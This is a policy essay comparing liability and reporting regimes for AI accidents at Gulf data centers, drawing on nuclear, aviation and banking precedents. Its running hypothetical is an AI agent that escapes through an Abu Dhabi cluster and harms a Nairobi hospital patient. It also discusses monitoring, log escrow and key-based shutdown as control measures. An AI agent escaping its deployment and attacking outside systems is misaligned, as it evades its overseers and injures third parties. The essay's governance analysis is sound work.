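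Suppose, using invented numbers, that the accident costs the hospital and the patient $60 million, and that the operator could cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 4 percent to 1 percent by spending $1 million a year on network monitoring. The expected saving is 0.03 × $60 million = $1.8 million a year, so somebody ought to buy the monitoring. Whether the operator does depends on how much of the $60 million it expects to pay.

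### One party answerable for everything

Nuclear law makes the operator of a plant pay for all the damage from an accident, whoever caused it, a rule lawyers call channelling. The main treaties are the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, and both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have joined the amended version of the Vienna Convention. These treaties cover compensation, while the nuclear safety convention covers licensing and supervision.

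Under channelling, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless, but they can sue only the operator. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and its liability is usually capped. If the insurance falls short, the state must cover the rest, up to the cap. The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims. The operator can recover money from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it or if an individual meant to cause the damage. American reactor makers wanted this arrangement in the 1950s because they were unwilling to build plants in Europe if victims there could sue them.

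The 2011 Fukushima accident showed what happens when the only liable party cannot pay. Japan had not joined any of the treaties, but its own law made the plant's operator, TEPCO, solely liable and required it to hold 120 billion yen in financial security. TEPCO has since paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, most of which the Japanese government had to advance. Victims also sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. A Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because of the sole-liability rule, so it did not have to decide whether the suppliers were at fault.

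If a treaty channelled AI liability to the developer, the hospital in Nairobi would know whom to sue and would only have to show that the agent caused the damage. The cloud operator would expect to pay no damages, so monitoring would save it nothing, but the developer could expect monitoring to save it $1.8 million a year. The developer could pay the operator $1 million to install the system and still save $800,000. Channelling can therefore produce good precautions through contracts if the developer can check the operator's work and has enough money or insurance to take a $60 million claim seriously.

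Channelling works less well for reporting. The operator that saw the odd traffic would have a duty to tell only its customer, the one party that could face a large bill. In nuclear power this matters less because radiation crosses borders and other countries can measure it. Swedish instruments detected the Chernobyl accident before the Soviet Union admitted it. The evidence of an agent's escape is mostly in the logs of the companies involved, so other countries could not detect it in the same way.

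### Each party answerable for its own acts

Civil aviation has a procedure for splitting safety duties between two countries. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country where an airline registers an aircraft is responsible for its airworthiness and its crew's licenses. This works well for an airline that registers its aircraft at home but poorly for leasing, because the country of registry may then have to oversee an aircraft that never enters its territory.

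The *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1980), from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), added Article 83 bis to deal with this. The country of registry may agree to transfer some or all of these duties to the country where the airline has its main place of business, and it "shall be relieved of responsibility" for whatever it transfers. Other countries have to respect the transfer only after the two governments have registered and published their agreement or notified them directly. An aeroplane under such an agreement must carry a certified summary of it, according to ICAO (2026), so an inspector at any airport can see which authority is responsible for each duty.

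The United States and the UAE could divide the supervision of a data center in much the same way. An American authority could keep supervising capability tests, for example, and transfer the supervision of filters and logs to an Emirati one. Kenya could then look up which authority to contact about each duty.

But governments have found it easier to sign these agreements than to use them. Article 83 bis entered into force only in June 1997, according to ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015). ICAO's 2013 paper of the same title reported that 162 countries had accepted the article but only 51 had taken part in a registered agreement. ICAO's auditors found that 68 percent of the countries that had accepted it had not changed their aviation laws and procedures to allow for transfers. Most of the agreements they reviewed transferred none of the registry's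 duties and instead covered surveillance that the airline's country had to do anyway. Fewer than a handful of the real transfers concerned airworthiness.

The largest failure came in 2022, when thirty Russian airlines were flying more than 700 aircraft registered in Bermuda, a British territory. Bermuda had transferred responsibility for pilot licensing and the rules of the air to Russia but remained responsible for airworthiness itself (Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority, *Article 83bis Agreement Bermuda-Russian Federation*, 2022). After Russia invaded Ukraine, sanctions stopped manufacturers from sending parts and safety data, and Bermuda's inspectors could not safely enter Russia. Bermuda's Civil Aviation Authority concluded that it could no longer tell whether the aircraft were safe and suspended all their airworthiness certificates from 12 March (*The Provisional Suspension of Certificates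 of Airworthiness*, 2022).

The suspension legally grounded the fleet, but Bermuda could not stop the aircraft in Moscow from flying. Their operators would have to re-register them in Russia to fly them, according to AIN's *Bermuda Suspends Russian Airlines’ Airworthiness Certificates* (2022). On 18 March ICAO (2022) told its members that several countries had reported aircraft that might be flying internationally with suspended certificates, and reminded them that an aircraft cannot have a valid registration in two countries. Russia had apparently ordered its side to suspend the agreement. Under the agreement's terms, all the duties would then return to Bermuda, whose inspectors could not enter Russia.

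In the Nairobi case, this form would make the developer responsible for the agent's behaviour, the operator for the network and G42 for the building. It would give the operator a good reason to buy the monitoring system. If the law required the operator to watch for attacks and to pay for damage that proper monitoring would have prevented, skipping the system would cost it more than buying it.

The weakness of assigning duties by list is that the lists can leave some out. The operator could say that it watched the network and that traffic to the software company looked like part of the agent's assigned job. The developer could say that it watched the agent and found the problem within a day. If neither company's list included warning outsiders whom the agent had reached through someone else's network, the hospital might not hear from either company.

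### One main bearer and a backstop

Bank supervisors have tried to prevent such gaps since the 1970s, because a bank with its head office in one country and branches in twenty can easily escape every country's supervision. In 1975 the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from the leading economies, agreed on a division of work that became known as the Concordat. The committee's *Authorisation Procedures for Banks' Foreign Establishments* (March 1983) described the basic aim as ensuring that "no foreign banking establishment escapes supervision".

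When Banco Ambrosiano collapsed in 1982, the Italian authorities moved its Italian business to a new bank and protected its Italian depositors. They disclaimed responsibility for the debts of its Luxembourg and Latin American subsidiaries, according to SUNS (1992). The Basel Committee rewrote its Concordat the next year. The new version, *Principles for the Supervision of Banks’ Foreign Establishments* (1983), adopted the principle that supervisors cannot be satisfied that a bank is sound unless they can examine its business worldwide. The supervisor in the bank's home country was to do this, and so had the main duty for the bank as a whole. Host supervisors watched the local offices and, as a backstop, were supposed to discourage or forbid a foreign bank from operating if they thought its home supervision was inadequate.

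This arrangement failed with the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Its parent company was in Luxembourg, but it ran its business largely from London and had offices around the world. Luxembourg could not supervise the whole group, so in 1988 supervisors from several countries set up a joint college to coordinate their work. The Bank of England closed BCCI in July 1991, after its auditors, Price Waterhouse, had reported the largest fraud in banking history.

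Lord Justice Bingham then investigated the British authorities. According to the government's summary in Hansard (1992), he concluded that the Bank of England had relied for too long on Luxembourg to take the leading role and had failed to pursue leads. Price Waterhouse and BCCI's majority shareholders (Abu Dhabi's ruling family and government) had discovered much of the fraud earlier but had not told the Bank plainly. A single case from 35 years ago is weak evidence of how the emirate would behave now, but it is an awkward precedent for any plan that relies on a Gulf state to report on a company it owns.

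The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) replaced part of the Concordat, which had only been a set of recommended guidelines, with firmer rules. A capable home supervisor had to oversee every international bank, home and host had to consent to each new foreign office, and the host could restrict or refuse a bank that did not meet the standards. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law review article, argued that this did not significantly improve matters and still left gaps through which banks could avoid regulation. Countries also disagreed on how to handle a failed bank. A BIS study of the BCCI liquidation explains that the United States paid the creditors of BCCI's American offices first and handed over only what remained, while Britain and Luxembourg treated a branch as part of the whole bank.

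If the law gave the developer the main duty to report the Nairobi accident and made the cloud operator the backstop, the developer would investigate first. The operator would see the traffic and probably assume that the developer, which knew its own agent, was dealing with it. It might go on assuming this for too long, much like the Bank of England. The operator would also expect to pay only if the developer failed, so it would have little reason to buy the monitoring for a rich customer that seemed competent.

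A fixed time limit would remove much of this problem. If the operator had to report 24 hours after it saw the traffic unless it had a copy of the developer's report, it would only have to check whether that copy had arrived, instead of deciding whether the developer had failed in its duty.

### Joint liability

Under joint liability, the hospital could claim the full $60 million from the developer, the operator or G42. Whoever paid could then recover shares from the others. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, imposes joint liability when several companies are liable for the same damage. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Joint liability mainly protects victims. They do not have to work out what each company did in the Abu Dhabi data center, and they still get paid if one of the companies is bankrupt.

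Joint liability also gives the companies a reason to check on one another. An operator that might have to pay for a developer's carelessness would want to see the developer's test results before renting out the machines. How much it would spend on its own precautions depends on how the companies divide the bill. With three equal shares, the monitoring would save the operator only a third of $1.8 million, or $600,000 a year, so it would not spend the $1 million on it. If a court divided the bill by fault, an operator without monitoring might have to bear most of it and would probably buy the system. But the court would then have to decide who was at fault, since joint liability only delays that decision until after the hospital is paid.

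Under joint liability, the hospital would sue whoever was easiest to collect from, most likely one of the American companies. That company might find it hard to recover G42's share in an Emirati court, and G42 could fairly object to paying for harm caused by an agent it could not see or control. Joint liability also gives all three a reason to stay silent, since an admission by one increases what they all owe. If they share a duty to report and any of them may file the report, each has an excuse to leave it to the others.

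The table applies the four forms to the accident, with the developer as the main bearer wherever the law has to choose one.

| Form | Who has most reason to notice | Who must stop the agent | Who must tell whom | Who pays or faces a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer answerable for everything | Developer | Developer | Developer tells the authorities and the hospital | Developer |
| Each answerable for its own acts | Developer for the agent; operator for the network | Each, within its own systems | Each tells the authority for its own acts; perhaps nobody tells the hospital | Whoever failed in its own acts |
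| Developer first, operator as backstop | Developer | Developer; operator if the developer does not | Developer tells the authorities; operator does so after a set time | Developer; operator if it also failed |
| Joint liability | All three, but weakly if the shares are equal | Any of them | Any of them | Whoever the hospital can collect from, with a claim against the others |

The table does not list the UAE as a payer because it is immune from suit. The UAE would receive the reports and order a shutdown if the companies hesitated. Because the agent's escape injured a patient, the state frontier laws might also require the developer to file a report with American officials, but they would not have to pass it on to Kenya.

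### The same accident at Humain

Now suppose the accident happens in one of Humain's planned Nvidia clusters in Saudi Arabia, where Humain would own the building and run the cluster, and that Humain also trained the model. The hospital would still notice first, but one company would now hold the agent's record and the network logs and control the power. Only the Saudi government, which owns Humain, could order it to stop.

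All four forms assume that the developer, the operator and the owner are different companies. When one company fills all three roles, as Humain does, the choice between the forms hardly matters. If the law makes one party answerable for everything, that party is Humain. If the law separates the duties, Humain owes all of them, and no other company can contradict its account. Joint liability does nothing unless another party, such as the Saudi state, accepts a share, and a backstop still needs somebody who doesn't work for Humain.

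The incentives for monitoring are better here than in Abu Dhabi. If Humain expects to pay the whole $60 million, it gains the full $1.8 million a year from the monitoring and should buy it, with no contract to negotiate or supplier to check. But its incentive to report an accident is worse, because nobody else has the evidence, and a company that thinks it can keep an accident secret may not expect to pay at all.

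An outsider would have to fill the gap. One candidate is an outside auditor at Humain with a legal duty to report directly to a foreign or international body. There is a precedent in Britain, where the government accepted Bingham's advice after BCCI to give auditors a legal duty to speak plainly to the supervisor, in place of professional guidance alone. Another candidate is Washington. The Trump administration has already required Saudi Arabia to give government-to-government assurances to buy advanced chips, according to Alper and Nellis of Reuters. The text is not public and the assurances reportedly concern chips, but they show that Riyadh is willing to make promises about Humain's machines, and it could add one about accidents.

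### Proposals for AI campuses

Most proposals for Gulf campuses combine several of these forms. Chavez suggests three layers. Agreements between governments would set the outer limits, such as how much computing power a country may have and for what uses. Standard export rules would apply the same audits, inspections and reports to every large site. Contracts between companies, like Microsoft's with G42, would turn these conditions into daily routines. He wants the balance to depend on who controls the site, with more left to contracts where an American company operates the cluster, and a firmer agreement between governments and stricter standard rules for a site like Humain's.

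This is sensible, and it deals with the Humain case better than a scheme that relies on American operators. Chavez also warns of "drift", in which an operator could add a few thousand chips, then some power, then another building, until it had a site that no official ever reviewed. A safety clause would have the same problem if it covered only the machines that existed when the governments signed it. He also proposes "bilateral" approvals, in which a close ally would help define the security standards and share their enforcement. That would answer some of the sovereignty objection, although he mainly has European allies in mind.

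Chavez's layers mostly aim to keep American influence and prevent leaks, so they would not oblige anyone to test a model or warn a hospital. The middle layer was to be the standard export program, the data center version of the validated end-user scheme. He acknowledges that it might not show officials how operators trained or used models. It also relied on the host country's assurances that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The program ended in November 2026, and the new customer checks do not replace the standing approval he had in mind.

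Companies can still impose safety duties on each other by contract. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, advises data center owners to get statements from customers about how they will use the machines, including for training, and to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts. The firm is concerned with Chinese customers, but the same contracts could require customers to provide test results and accident reports.

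The US draft rule that Reuters and Bloomberg reported on 5 March 2026 went furthest in linking the duty to the size of the site. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described draft regulations that would require American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Published accounts disagree about the details, so the table compares Alper and Nellis, who cite a document that Reuters saw, with Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

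| Size of order | Alper and Nellis | Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 chips | License possibly needed; exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and software stops the buyer from clustering them | Faster approval |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances between governments | Prior authorization, disclosure of business activities and possible inspections |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export officials as well | The same |
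| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in US data centers, or security guarantees | Investment in US data centers, and assurances between governments |

The reports disagree mainly about when the host government would have to take part. Reuters reports that its participation could be needed for an order of up to 100,000 chips. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, and Tom's Hardware both put the threshold above 200,000 chips owned by one company in one country. Outsiders cannot settle this without the published text. In both accounts, the requirements grow with the size of the order, and the largest orders need promises from the host government.

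The Commerce Department confirmed it was discussing new rules but denied they would resemble the Biden administration's. It said it wanted to formalize the approach of the Saudi and Emirati deals. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, told Reuters that the rule could reduce smuggling to China but was so broad that it looked like a tool for bargaining with allies. On Friday 13 March, about a week after the draft became public, the White House budget office's website showed that the department had withdrawn it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official called the discussions preliminary.

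The draft's thresholds made more sense for preventing chip theft than they would for safety. A bigger order means more chips to steal, and a government's promise matters more when more is at stake. But like the limit in the November rule, these thresholds would miss a dangerous agent running on a single server. According to Alper and Nellis, the draft added government assurances to the license and the visits instead of replacing them, which was the right choice.

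### What a clause has to specify

Negotiators could put a safety clause in an agreement between the two governments and repeat it in Emirati licenses and in the contracts of the companies on the site. The clause needs to name one company responsible for each task: testing the model, retesting it after changes, watching the agent, watching the network, stopping an attack, keeping the records and sending each notice. It should name companies and not only roles, because one company may have three roles and a "developer" may be hard to identify after a customer has fine-tuned the model. It should also cover every machine the operator adds later, to deal with drift.

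The recipients of accident notices should also be named. "The US government" is too vague, since the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November export rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agencies disagreed. A first notice about the Nairobi accident should go to one Emirati authority, one American agency, and Kenya's national computer incident team, which can find the hospital faster than an engineer in San Francisco. Chavez suggests posting AI officers at important American embassies, and one in Abu Dhabi could be a useful contact. The two governments should also publish a short summary of who answers for what, like the one that leased aircraft carry, so that Kenya knows whom to call if its hospital is the first to notice an accident.

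Each step should have its own deadline. The operator should preserve its logs immediately, and the first notice could be due within 24 hours, with a full account two weeks later. Much as in New York and Illinois, each company's time should start when it has facts that suggest an attack on an outside system. The operator's early warning would then count even before the developer had confirmed the cause.

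Investigators will need access to what several parties hold, so the parties should agree on the terms before an accident. The clause should list the records and who may read them, set a deadline for producing them, and cover visas and entry to the building. Bermuda had a clear legal right to inspect its aircraft but could not use it, so a right of entry alone is not enough. The operator could keep an encrypted copy of the logs in another country, with the key divided so that neither government could open it alone. The UAE could then keep its ministries' requests private in ordinary times, and a dispute between the governments would not destroy the evidence, though it might well delay access to it.

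A fallback has to cover cases where a party is missing. The developer might go bankrupt, the US operator might leave, or an open model's maker might have no connection to the site. The agreement between Bermuda and Russia had a fallback, but it returned the duties to the party least able to perform them. A better clause would pass each duty only to a party that had accepted it in advance and shown it could do the work. If no such party existed, the operator would have to stop running frontier models on the cluster until one appeared. Enforcing that against an unwilling operator would be difficult, as it was with the aircraft in Russia. Open models have no encryption keys, but the developer of a closed model could perhaps keep its keys abroad and renew them every few weeks, so that the model would stop loading if the renewals stopped.

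Finally, the sanction should suit the party. A court can fine an American company, while G42 and Humain would probably worry more about losing their next delivery of chips. There should be small sanctions as well as large ones. Bingham thought that all of the Bank of England's options in the summer of 1991 were unattractive, and closing BCCI did hurt its depositors. An authority whose only sanction is to shut down a whole cluster, which would also disrupt the ministries that depend on it, will hesitate to do so over a late report, but it might be willing to impose a daily fine. The penalty for hiding an accident should be clearly higher than the penalty for having one, or a careful lawyer might advise a client not to report it.

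### Blaming the other party

The usual objection to shared duties is that each party will blame another, which a single responsible party could not do. The BCCI case supports this objection. The Bank of England relied on Luxembourg's supervision, and neither the auditors nor the shareholders spoke plainly. Afterwards, the British government could say that the criminals were responsible. In the Nairobi case, the developer could blame the operator's network, the operator could blame the developer's agent, and both could point out that the UAE had licensed the site.

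The objection that divided duties let each party blame the others is strong against a clause that gives "the parties" a general duty to cooperate. It is much weaker against a clause that names one company for each act, because the operator cannot excuse a missing network log by criticising the model. Giving every duty to one party would not end the blaming either. A developer that had to pay for everything would still blame the operator and try to recover the money under their contract.

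It would be better if the dispute did not delay anything urgent. Each company should have to report what it saw, whether or not another has reported, and a report should not count as an admission of fault. Kenya might then get two notices about the same attack, and any differences between them would show investigators where to look first. The hospital should be able to claim from one named company, backed by compulsory insurance, and the companies could then claim from one another according to fault. This would give the hospital the protection of channelling while leaving the operator a reason to buy the monitoring. The nuclear treaties mostly rule out these later claims against suppliers, to spare them lawsuits and insurance costs. AI companies would object to the same burdens, and their customers would bear some of the cost.

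Agreement among the parties to say nothing is also a bigger problem than blame. The cloud operator may own part of the developer, G42 may want both as tenants, and Abu Dhabi may be a customer of all three. If they all preferred silence, the first report would have to come from the hospital, and the clause should oblige the Emirati and American authorities to read it and ask every company on the site for its records. Separate duties would help only once an investigation began, by giving investigators more logs to compare and more employees who might talk.
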